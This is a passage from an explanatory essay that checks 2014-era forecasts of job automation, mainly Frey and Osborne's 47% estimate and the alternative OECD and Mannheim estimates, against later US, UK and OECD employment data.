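# How practitioner and academic forecasts about work from around 2014 turned out

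## What was predicted about work around 2014 and how a prediction can be checked

Around 2014 consultancies, universities, professional bodies and think tanks published many predictions about work, often for a year between 2020 and 2030. Some were about how many jobs computers and robots would take over, and others were about how people would work, for instance whether they would have a permanent employer or go to an office. Labour markets in the rich countries had been slow to recover from the 2008 financial crisis (US unemployment was still 7.4% in 2013, against 4.6% in 2007), and computers had started doing things that economists had recently thought were out of reach. The most famous figure came from Oxford. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. A year later Gartner, a US technology research and advisory firm, predicted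 that machines would take over one job in three by 2025, as reported in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014). Many of the target years have now passed, so those predictions can be compared with what happened.

### Who made the forecasts

An academic forecast is a prediction or risk estimate that university researchers publish with its method, so that others can criticize the method. A practitioner forecast comes from a consultancy, research firm, professional association or think tank, and its readers are mainly managers or policymakers. Government statisticians are a separate case. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation ten years ahead and also collects the data used to check its projections.

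Practitioners and academics often cite one another. Workplace Insight's *Why we should be wary of expert predictions for 2014* (2014), published that January on a trade site for people who design and manage offices, complained that forecasters in the sector tend to know one subject well and have an interest in drawing attention to it. It cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had scored pundits' forecasts and found that generalists beat specialists and that formal statistical models beat both. Frey and Osborne's paper, in turn, cites the consultancy McKinsey for the finding that 44% of firms that had cut staff since the 2008 crisis had done so through automation. Academic and consultancy forecasts therefore rest partly on the same material, and the method behind a forecast may matter more than who published it.

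### Kinds of statement

An exposure estimate gives the share of jobs or tasks that a technology could perform, not how many jobs will be lost or when. Frey and Osborne's 47% is one such estimate. They based their approach partly on the work of the economist Alan Blinder, who estimated in 2009 that 22 to 29% of US jobs could be moved abroad, either already or within a decade or two.

A dated prediction is a statement that something will be true by a named year, like Gartner's prediction about one job in three by 2025. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond* advised clients to use the predictions as planning assumptions and to watch for early signs of whether each one was "trending toward truth or away from it".

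A projection is a figure for a future year calculated from past trends and stated assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2010 to 2020 were based on historical staffing patterns and, as Frey and Osborne point out, allowed for normal technological progress but no breakthroughs. If such a projection turns out wrong, the first thing to check is whether its stated assumptions held.

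A scenario describes one possible future among several, with no probability attached. Publishers usually issue scenarios in sets. For example, big corporations might look after their staff for life in one scenario, while almost everybody freelances in another. A set like that is hard to prove wrong because whatever happens will look a bit like one of the scenarios.

For *The 2014 Survey* (2014), an opinion poll, Elon University and the Pew Internet Project asked "internet experts and highly engaged netizens" whether they expected AI and robots to have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. The question gives a date, so the answers can be right or wrong. The respondents had a strong interest in the internet but did not necessarily know much about labour markets.

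### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work, such as reversing a truck into a loading bay. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as "truck driver". Much of the disagreement about automation comes from confusing the three. If a machine takes over half of truck drivers' tasks, it may eliminate no jobs, because the drivers spend the time on other work, or it may eliminate half of them, because firms need half as many drivers.

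Frey and Osborne assessed 702 whole occupations and labelled one automatable only if they thought machines could do every task in it. Studies based on survey data from individual workers found far lower shares of automatable jobs: 14% in one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 9% in one from the University of Mannheim. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey dispute both figures but agree that their method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work.

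A routine task is one that follows rules explicit enough for conventional software or machines to perform it. Posting payments to a ledger is routine in this sense, but driving to the same depot every morning is not, however monotonous, because nobody can write rules for everything that might happen on the road. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of what a programmer could not capture in rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, which shows that forecasts about what machines will not do can also go wrong quickly.

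### The tests

Five questions cover most of what one would want to know about an old forecast.

- Can anyone check it? This takes a quantity that somebody measures, a defined group of workers or workplaces, and a date.
- Was the direction right?
- Was the size right?
- Was the timing right? If a change arrives in 2030 instead of 2020, the forecaster had a point, though this is no comfort to a firm that planned for 2020.
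- Did it rank occupations correctly? Someone may be badly wrong about the total and still be right that cashiers would lose more ground than nurses.

An old example shows why these should be kept apart. In 1960 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that computers would bring a decline in routine jobs. In 2003 Levy, Murnane and their colleague David Autor showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980. Simon was right about the direction of the change and the kind of job affected. His prediction can't be scored on size or timing because he gave no timeline. Osborne and Frey praise him for that caution, but it may have made the prediction less useful to a company planning in 1961.

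Passing these tests means little unless the forecast also does better than an alternative. The obvious alternative is the naive forecast that the recent trend will continue, which is enough to get the direction right when something already rising keeps rising. Tetlock's result is a reason to take the naive forecast seriously, even though his pundits were mostly not forecasting workplaces. For rankings, the equivalent alternative is an established way of explaining which occupations grow and shrink. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the 47% study, examines whether the 2013 risk scores can explain changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018, and compares them with standard approaches.

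### Employment in 2014 and now

We can check all the predictions of mass job loss against the same employment totals. The American figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, with the latest month from its *The Employment Situation* (2026). The British annual figures come from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* in FRED, a US database that republishes OECD series, and the latest quarter comes from the Office for National Statistics' *Employment and employee types* (2026).

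| | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 | Latest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, people in work | 146.3m | 157.5m | 147.8m | 163.5m | 163.6m (November) |
| US, unemployment rate | 6.2% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% (November) |
| UK, people in work | 30.8m | 32.9m | 32.6m | 34.2m | 34.6m (July to September) |

British unemployment was 4.6% in July to September 2026 (EconoTimes, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*, 2026), down from about 6% in 2014. Employment across the OECD was at an all-time high of 670 million in May 2026 (DevelopmentAid, *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind*, 2026). The OECD unemployment rate was 4.9% in July 2026, close to the record low of 4.8% from June 2023 (OECD, *Unemployment rates updated September 2026*, 2026), and down from about 7% in 2014.

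Some of this growth comes from population growth. The number of employed Americans rose by almost 12% between 2014 and 2025, but the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job barely moved, from 59.0% to 59.7%. In November 2026 it was 59.3%, and total US employment had been roughly flat over the previous year. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The totals therefore rule out a collapse of employment, but particular occupations could still have suffered heavy losses, or jobs could have become worse.

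The figures are imperfect. The American average for 2025 leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that revised population estimates affect comparisons over time. The Office for National Statistics warns of volatility in its survey estimates, particularly for mid-2023 and 2024. Any resulting errors are far smaller than the changes that the boldest forecasters predicted.

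The same table can produce a naive forecast, but the result depends on the starting year. US employment grew by about 1.8 million a year from 2010 to 2014. Extending that trend gives 166.2 million people in work in 2025, which is 1.7% too high. Starting the trend in 2004 instead, to include the recession, gives 154.1 million, almost 6% too low. I don't think any choice of period is neutral, so anyone who uses a naive forecast as a benchmark should give the starting year and say so if a different one changes the verdict.

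### Two headline claims under the tests

The claim that "47% of jobs are at risk" is true if equipment that can do all the tasks of the occupations in question exists at some point. It is hard to show that the claim is false, because Frey and Osborne set no firm deadline. They wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". A generous reading puts the deadline at 2033, but on a strict reading there is none, and the claim could never be shown false. Record employment doesn't count against the estimate either, since Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

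A prediction that a job can be automated needs surprisingly little evidence to support it. Osborne and Frey's algorithm rated waiters as automatable although their own experts had not, and they consider that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain may be enough to show that a machine can do the work, but it doesn't show how many waiters there will be.

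Osborne and Frey conclude that their study "wasn't even a prediction". That description fits the headline number better than the paper, in which they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". This is a claim about which occupations computers would replace first and, loosely, when. Anyone with employment figures by occupation can test the order.

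"One in three jobs gone by 2025" looks much easier to check because it has a number and a date. If it means a net loss of a third of all jobs, it was far off. A third of American employment in 2014 was 49 million jobs, and losing them would have left about 98 million people in work. The actual figure for 2025 was 163.5 million.

But Gartner predicted that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines", and a new job can replace a converted one. Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025* quotes Gartner's analyst Andrea Di Maio as saying that "jobs will certainly be created". If the claim is only about the jobs lost, total employment can't settle it. For that claim to be true, American employers would have had to add some 66 million other jobs in eleven years to reach the 2025 total, and the evidence would be a large group of occupations whose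 headcount collapsed while machines kept doing their work. Channel Daily News (2014) reported a clarification from Gartner that the predictions had more to do with a shift in the relationship between people and machines. That reading is looser still, and nobody can say what observation in 2025 would have contradicted it.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 hit in 2020, the year many forecasters had picked as their target. Between 2019 and 2020 the number of Americans in work fell by almost 10 million and unemployment more than doubled. By 2022 employment was above its 2019 level again. The naive forecast that starts from 2010 is therefore 2.2 million too low for 2019, 9.4 million too high for 2020, and 2.7 million too high for 2025. A 2014 prediction that automation would destroy millions of jobs by 2020 would look right if checked only against that year, even though the pandemic caused the losses.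 Forecasts for 2020 therefore need checking against 2019 and 2022 as well.

The size of the distortion also depends on the country. In Britain, the government paid much of the wages of staff whom employers kept on, and employment fell by only about 1% in 2020.

The Office for National Statistics describes the shift towards hybrid work, in which people split the week between home and workplace, as a legacy of the pandemic. A forecaster who expected better technology to cause this shift was right about the outcome but at best partly right about the cause. I would give credit for the outcome but not for the explanation, because one would use the explanation to make the next forecast.

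### Which forecasts there are to check

No complete register of forecasts from 2014 exists, so a reader can score only those that somebody documented and many people repeated. These are not a fair sample. Workplace Insight noted in January 2014 that many recent forecasts described work in 2020 as not very different from work at the time, but such forecasts make weaker headlines than a claim that robots will take a third of all jobs. The surviving forecasts are therefore probably bolder and more often wrong than forecasts as a whole, especially those from practitioners, which reached the public through conference speeches and press coverage. They cannot be used to calculate a hit rate for consultancies as a group.

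Forecasters seldom help people check their predictions. According to the same article, *The Economist* has published a list of its hits and misses, but most others seem to pretend their misses never happened. Second-hand reports also add errors, so the original wording is the one to score where it survives. Channel Daily News, for example, gave the deadline for Gartner's one-job-in-three prediction as 2015 instead of 2025.

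## The academic estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers and robots might soon be able to take over. Employment history was little help because most of the technology they had in mind had not yet reached ordinary workplaces, so they had specialists judge a small number of occupations and trained an algorithm to extend those judgements to the rest. They published this method, so anyone can examine how they reached 47%. The paper appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017 with the same figure.

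### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

Frey and Osborne took their data on occupations from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. They matched its 2010 version to official employment statistics, which left them with 702 occupations covering 97% of American jobs.

At a workshop in Oxford University's engineering department, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the 702 occupations 1 if machines could do the whole job and 0 if not. They asked whether the job's tasks could be specified well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to do them, given plenty of data. The group worked by "eyeballing" the O*NET descriptions and labelled only the occupations it felt most confident about. It also allowed for employers simplifying the work so that machines could do it, for example by having robots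 make wall panels in a factory instead of on a building site.

The group marked 37 of the 70 as automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers, fast-food cooks, paralegals, loan officers and accountants. The other 33 included chief executives, clergy, plumbers, hairdressers, economists, and hunters and trappers. The economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland list all 70 in *Behind the headline number* and class 20 of them as routine work. The group had marked 19 of those 20 as automatable, all but plumbers. Economists already expected computers to take over routine work, so the labels were new only for the 18 non-routine occupations marked as automatable, such as accountants and dishwashers.

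Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the researchers' opinions, or how many researchers there were. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, put the number of researchers at 70, and others have repeated this figure, but it looks like a mix-up with the number of occupations.

### Nine ratings and a classifier

Frey and Osborne thought machines would struggle with three kinds of work for at least a decade or two. They called these engineering bottlenecks and picked nine O*NET variables to represent them.

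- Perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence, meaning the ability to come up with things that are both new and valuable: originality and knowledge of fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

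O*NET rates how much of each an occupation requires. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high. This gives each occupation nine numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with nine dimensions.

The algorithm, a Gaussian process classifier, assumes that every occupation has a hidden automatability score, f, and that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. In the version Frey and Osborne chose, the link between two occupations weakens with the distance d between their ratings as exp(−d²/2ℓ²). A larger ℓ lets an occupation affect the scores of less similar ones. Occupations marked 1 raise the scores of similar occupations, and those marked 0 lower them. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, so scores of −2, 0 and 2 give 0.12, 0.5 and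 0.88. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 ends up near 0.5 because none of them shifts its score much.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Gaussian process scored 0.894, and a simpler model that gives each variable a fixed weight scored 0.827.

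Frey and Osborne concluded that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related" to the O*NET variables, and the test supports that. But the test measured how well the classifier matched the judgements made at the workshop, not whether those judgements were correct. If the researchers had made the same mistake about every office job, the classifier would have learned it and scored about as well.

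The classifier also allows for errors in the hand labels and can override them, as it did with waiters. It estimates whether an occupation is "truly computerisable", which Frey and Osborne say one can judge only once computerisation has happened, "at some indeterminate point in the future". Retail salespersons have a probability of 0.92, which means that their ratings closely resemble those of occupations marked 1, not that they have a 92% chance of losing their jobs.

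### From probabilities to a percentage

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. They gave no reason for choosing 0.7. Based on 2010 employment, 47% of jobs were in the high-risk group, 19% in the middle and 33% in the low-risk group. They classified each occupation as a whole, so everyone in an occupation at 0.71 counted as high-risk, while no one in an occupation at 0.69 did.

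Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for other cut-offs. They also built two models from the same 70 labels and nine variables. One is an ordinary logit, which gives each variable a fixed weight. The other is an extended logit, which allows for curved relationships and some interactions between variables. The table shows the percentage of American employees in occupations above each cut-off.

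| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Ordinary logit | Extended logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| 0.60 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 |
| 0.70 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| 0.80 | 42.6 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 | 30.5 | 46.5 |

(The figure at 0.7 is 48.2 instead of 47 probably because Coelli and Borland left out the self-employed.)

With the same labels and model but a different cut-off, Frey and Osborne could have reported that nearly two thirds of jobs were at risk, or fewer than a third. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it matters about as much as anything else in the paper. The more complex algorithm did not inflate the number, since both logit models give a higher share than Frey and Osborne's model at the 0.7 cut-off. All three models use the same 70 labels, more than half of which were 1 (automatable).

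### What Frey and Osborne said the number meant

Frey and Osborne qualify their estimate in several ways besides the "unspecified number of years". They say they did not account for future wages, the price of machines, regulation or public resistance, and that technology is hard to predict. As an example, they mention Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who expected in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. They also held the mix of jobs fixed as it was in 2010, so the estimate does not cover new occupations.

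Elsewhere they went further, writing in the introduction that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". In the results section they suggested reading the probabilities as a "rough timeline" and predicted two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau". Most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff would be replaced in the first wave.

Coelli and Borland object specifically to the two waves. The plateau between them appears because few occupations have middling probabilities. They think this pattern is an artefact, because a model of this type, trained on yes/no labels that split about evenly, tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. If they are right, the gap in the middle comes from the statistical method and is not evidence about the pace of engineering.

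Frey and Osborne's later descriptions of the paper do not settle whether it was a forecast. In 2018 they denied that it was one. *Robot-proof* (2019), published on the website of the Oxford Martin School, where both of them worked, called it a "startling prediction". Seven years after the paper came out, Frey told the New Statesman, a British magazine, that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". In the same interview he distinguished jobs at risk of automation from jobs that firms will automate, so he may have been using "prediction" loosely, as consultancies and newspapers did.

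### Doubts about the labels

Accountants and auditors are the hardest case to explain. O*NET lists 17 tasks for them, including interviewing workers, discussing financial and regulatory matters with company officials, and recommending changes to management. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how the group agreed that machines could do all of them. They suspect that the researchers knew little about the occupations beyond a short description, and that technology specialists tend to overestimate the effects of technology.

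They also object to the assumption that the data would be available. For many skilled workers, getting the information is a large part of the job. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that the workshop marked as automatable, 12 score average or above in O*NET on "getting information".

In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked three groups to label the same 70 occupations as the Oxford workshop, which had marked 37 of them as at risk. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 101 robotics experts marked 29.0 as at risk on average and 200 AI experts marked 31.1. The third group, 473 readers of the news site The Conversation, marked 36.5, but they had come to the survey through an article that discussed the 47% study, which may have influenced them.

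Walsh's comparison with the Oxford workshop is flawed because he asked about the next two decades, while the Oxford question had no date. Some experts may have thought that machines would do a job eventually but not by 2037. The Oxford group could also skip occupations it was unsure about. Even so, Walsh's experts marked 16 to 22% fewer occupations as automatable than the workshop had, and Walsh (2023), in *More than programming?*, argues that this would have lowered the headline figure considerably. A classifier trained on examples of which half are marked automatable will tend to mark about half of all other occupations the same way. Walsh reported only the counts, not a new version of the 47%.

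Respondents who expected machines to take longer to match people at most professions also marked fewer occupations as at risk. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance of this happening was 2061, compared with 2039 for readers of The Conversation. The experts' caution therefore doesn't prove that they were right. By 2023 Walsh thought that image generators had given graphic designers reason to worry, and that one programmer with an AI coding tool might do the work of several. Frey and Osborne had expected such creative work to resist automation for decades.

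Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, so occupations that need a lot of it should have low probabilities. Instead, their average manual dexterity rating was 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found that the three perception and manipulation variables had no clear relation to the workshop's labels, but that the classifier gave higher probabilities to occupations that scored higher on them. They think this is because jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality and persuasion, which the classifier had learned to associate with low risk. One of Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks therefore did little or nothing to mark jobs as hard to automate.

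Individual scores can look odd as a result. Brandes and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, noted that calling a job 87% automatable could mean that machines can do 87% of its tasks or that every task is 87% doable. They spread each occupation's probability over its tasks, requiring similar tasks in different occupations to have similar values. For more than half the occupations, the value implied by similar tasks elsewhere was within 20 percentage points of the original. But the value for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, and the value for supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%.

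Frey and Osborne gave computer programmers a 48% probability of computerisation and developers of application software 4%, although many of their tasks are similar. The 4% also conflicts with the paper's own statement that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". The score for a single occupation therefore deserves little trust unless someone has checked the tasks behind it. Others have since tried to avoid labelling whole occupations. A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, surveyed AI experts about roughly 100 separate skills and abilities.

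### The 9% and 14% estimates

The best-known alternative estimate is based on what individual workers do. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) argues that technology takes over tasks but rarely whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do quite different tasks. The three economists worked at a research institute in Mannheim, but the OECD commissioned and published the paper, so people sometimes attribute its 9% estimate to the OECD.

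They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers report how often they do things like teaching, selling or working with their hands. They linked each American respondent to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, but the survey data gave occupations only in broad groups, so each person matched several occupations and therefore several probabilities. To deal with this, they fitted a model relating people's tasks to the candidate probabilities, gave more weight to the candidates closest to the model's prediction, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. The final model gave each worker a single probability. Only 9% of American workers came out at 0.7 or above. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9%, and national figures ran from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

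Arntz and colleagues regard group work and face-to-face contact as hard to automate. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks do neither, although Frey and Osborne give the occupation a 98% probability of automation. For retail salespersons, the figures are 4% and 92%. But Frey and Osborne had already considered cashiers and rental clerks, and argued that dealing with customers does not necessarily take much social intelligence. Self-service tills have replaced many cashiers, even though cashiers talk to people all day.

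The second alternative is an OECD working paper of March 2018, *Automation, skills use and training*, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. They used the workshop's original judgements, but chose survey questions that matched the original bottlenecks and used finer occupation codes. According to Quintini's 2019 conference slides, also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, they built the model on the Canadian part of the survey because it had detailed codes. They then estimated the probability of automation for each worker in 32 countries. About 14% of jobs had a probability above 70%, which corresponds to over 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% had a probability between 50 and 70%.

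The OECD's figure for the United States alone was 10%. People often compare the 47% with the OECD's 14%, but the 14% covers all the participating countries, from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Arntz and colleagues attribute the gap to variation within occupations. In their follow-up article, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) report that 38% of US jobs were at risk when everyone in an occupation was treated alike, but only 9% when individual tasks were taken into account.

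Coelli and Borland are sceptical of that explanation, although they are equally critical of the 47%. They think the gap comes mainly from coarse data. The survey sorts workers into only 39 occupation groups and asks about a fixed list of tasks. Suppose one group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 0.95 probability of automation and the other with 0.05. Frey and Osborne would count half the group as high-risk. If the survey questions do not distinguish the two occupations, the model gives every worker a probability of about 0.5 and counts none of them as high-risk, even if all workers within each occupation do exactly the same tasks.

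The OECD's later result partly tests this. Its model used finer occupation codes, which should have moved the US estimate back towards 47% if broad occupation groups were the whole problem, but the estimate only reached 10%. The limited list of task questions could still be the problem, because the OECD had to use the same survey.

Osborne and Frey replied to both studies in 2018. They objected that the Mannheim study's model includes workers' sex, education and income alongside their tasks. In such a model, an accountant becomes safer from automation by earning more, and a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is fair, because a self-driving taxi would replace both drivers.

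The OECD study leaves out such personal characteristics, so Frey and Osborne objected to it on different grounds. They found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain a drop from 47% to 14%, and asked the OECD to publish the spread of risk within each occupation. They added that employers simplify work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different jobs depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the rich countries ended up with tractors. Two years later, Frey told the New Statesman that he was still waiting for the OECD's figures, and the OECD did not reply to the magazine in time for publication.

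Frey and Osborne also pointed out that their non-linear model reproduces held-out workshop labels better than the OECD's linear one. This is correct, and it is the only accuracy measure the two studies share, but it again measures agreement with the workshop. They thought 9% and 14% looked extremely low compared with the changes of the twentieth century, when agriculture fell from over 40% of the workforce to less than 2%. That comparison suits an estimate with no deadline, but it gives little support to "a decade or two" because the change in agriculture took several generations.

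Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, offer another explanation, the type of statistical model. They asked 35 Austrian specialists, some from machine learning and some from industry, whether algorithms or robots would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks of 100 common occupations within ten years. In the yes/no version of the model, an occupation got a label only if at least 75% of the specialists agreed. Lorry drivers (79% yes) were labelled 1, waiters (18%) were labelled 0, and accountants (63%) got no label. In the fractional version, the model learned from the percentages themselves.

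The yes/no model produced probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so it put many people in the high-risk group. The fractional model produced a bell-shaped curve with few people above 0.7. Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the choice of model, more than differences between workers, explains why the published estimates disagree. This fits the 9% estimate well, because Arntz and colleagues used a fractional model, but it fits the 14% estimate less well, because Nedelkoska and Quintini trained their model on the workshop's yes/no labels. I think that no single cause explains the whole gap, and that the published studies don't show how many percentage points each cause contributes.

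When Stephany and Lorenz switched models, the probabilities of automation for Austrian jobs moved towards the average, but the ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed, with clerical workers most at risk both times. The share of jobs "at high risk" depends heavily on the cut-off and the model, so the ranking is the part of the 47% study worth testing against employment figures.

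## What happened to the occupations marked as high risk

Since 2013 several groups of researchers have compared risk scores like Frey and Osborne's with employment figures. The high-risk occupations have not disappeared, and as a group they grew in the years before the pandemic. They shrank on average in only one study, by 3%, and that study covers just 70 unusual occupations. High-risk occupations mostly grew more slowly than the rest, so the scores were somewhat more useful for predicting relative growth than job losses. But an older and simpler way of sorting American occupations explains the difference in growth better than the scores do.

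### American occupations from 2013 to 2018

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland calculated how employment changed between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no figure for hunters and trappers.) Giving larger occupations more weight, they found that employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and by 10.9% in the others.

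The gap of 3.5 percentage points may be luck, since a gap at least that big would turn up about one time in seven even if the high-risk label had nothing to do with growth. The full scores predicted growth better than the yes/no label because they also separate an occupation at 0.72 from one at 0.98. The best-fitting straight line puts growth at 13.0% for an occupation with a score of 0 and 6.4% for one with a score of 1. A slope that steep would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The scores therefore contained some information about which occupations would lag, but they account for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations. That share fell to 1% when Coelli and Borland instead started in 2010, the year of the occupational data behind the scores.

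Coelli and Borland's test was lenient. They checked only whether occupations with higher scores tended to do worse, not whether the scores predicted the right number of jobs, because they accepted that Frey and Osborne had left out wages, demand and everything else that affects employment.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that advocates faster adoption of new technology, ran a rougher comparison up to the end of 2021. Its report *Oops* (2022) blames Frey and Osborne for a "techno panic", but still found that occupations with higher scores did slightly worse. The correlation was 0.26, which would account for about 7% of the variation. Its most striking example is that insurance underwriters, with one of the highest scores (0.99), grew by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, with the lowest, shrank by 8.9%. Such pairs prove little, because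 telemarketers also scored 0.99 and lost about half their jobs. ITIF also treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs that technology would eliminate within 20 years, and declares it wrong after nine.

### Risk scores against routine work

Under the older theory, from Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 study, computers take over routine work. It sorts occupations by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual, which gives four groups:

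- routine cognitive: office, administrative and sales jobs
- routine manual: production workers and machine operators
- non-routine cognitive: managers, professionals and technicians
- non-routine manual: cleaning, food, security and personal services

Frey and Osborne said this framework was inadequate for technology that could go beyond routine tasks. If they were right, their scores should improve employment predictions that already account for which of the four groups an occupation belongs to.

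Coelli and Borland tested this with a regression, a calculation that separates the influence of several factors on an outcome. In effect, it measures whether, among routine office and sales occupations, those with higher scores grew less. It does the same within each of the other groups and combines the results. If the scores only reflect that clerks as a group are doing badly, the scores' influence will disappear when clerks are compared with other clerks.

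Most of the difference in growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations disappears within the four occupational groups. Across all occupations, growth differed by 6.6 percentage points between a risk score of 0 and a score of 1. Within the groups it differed by 2.7 points, and a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in three. Routine cognitive occupations grew by only about 1%, while each of the other groups grew by 11 or 12%. The groups alone account for 8.2% of the variation in growth, and the groups and scores together account for 8.4%, so the scores added 0.2 percentage points to what economists could have predicted without them. A finer index of how much routine work each occupation involves gave much the same result.

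Frey and Osborne's risk scores overlap with the older grouping of jobs into routine and non-routine. They rated 81% of routine cognitive employment as high risk, compared with 12% of non-routine cognitive employment. Their list differed most from the older theory on jobs that theory considered fairly safe, such as fast-food cooks and dishwashers. It put almost half of non-routine manual employment at high risk, but that group as a whole grew as fast as managers and professionals did.

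One result is more favorable to Frey and Osborne. They argued that work needing skilled hands in awkward places would be hard to automate, although their scores hardly reflect this. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into thirds by how much of this skill they require, and the lowest third grew 6.3 points less than the middle third. The highest third did no better than the middle, so the evidence is weak, but Frey and Osborne's reasoning about dexterity may have been better than the scores from the workshop.

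### Twenty-one countries from 2012 to 2019

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports a larger gap. It summarises research by Georgieff and Milanez, who followed 38 broad occupation groups in 21 countries. On average, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of the groups and by 18% in the less risky half.

This tests the 47% estimate only indirectly, because Georgieff and Milanez ranked occupations by the OECD's own estimates, which put 14% of jobs at high risk. The two rankings are related, though, because the OECD's model was trained on the Oxford workshop's labels. "High risk" is also a looser term here, since even among food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, the OECD considered only half the jobs to be at high risk.

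Employment rose in all 21 countries, from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. Part of the growth was recovery from the financial crisis. Only a few groups of occupations shrank. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among "other clerical support workers", and it also fell among printing and handicraft workers and metal and machinery workers. The OECD calls all the shrinking groups high-risk, although its own ranking puts one of them, sales workers, slightly below average risk. The forecast was furthest off for food preparation assistants, whose employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals.

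The OECD concluded that its estimates were "good predictors of subsequent employment growth" for occupations. But clerks and metalworkers do a lot of routine work, and the OECD brief does not report how well simply sorting occupations by routine work would have predicted growth in the same data. I would not call the estimates good predictors until somebody has made that comparison, as Coelli and Borland did in their own study.

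Countries with more jobs at risk of automation in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, and neither did countries that installed more robots. The OECD suggests that automation made goods cheaper, so people bought more of them and firms needed more staff. Productivity grew faster in the countries with more jobs at risk, but the OECD calls this evidence only suggestive.

The brief also reports that 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The employment rate of people with little education nevertheless kept pace with everyone else's, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. Jobs also became slightly less stable where the risk was higher. For every 10 points of extra risk, workers' time with their employer, adjusted for age, fell by about a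 month over the seven years.

### The examples that automation writers chose

In 2022, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined employment in occupations that four widely cited works on automation gave as examples of jobs under threat. The 27 occupations in his tables, which included truck drivers, cashiers and lawyers, employed about a fifth of American workers. Their employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6%.

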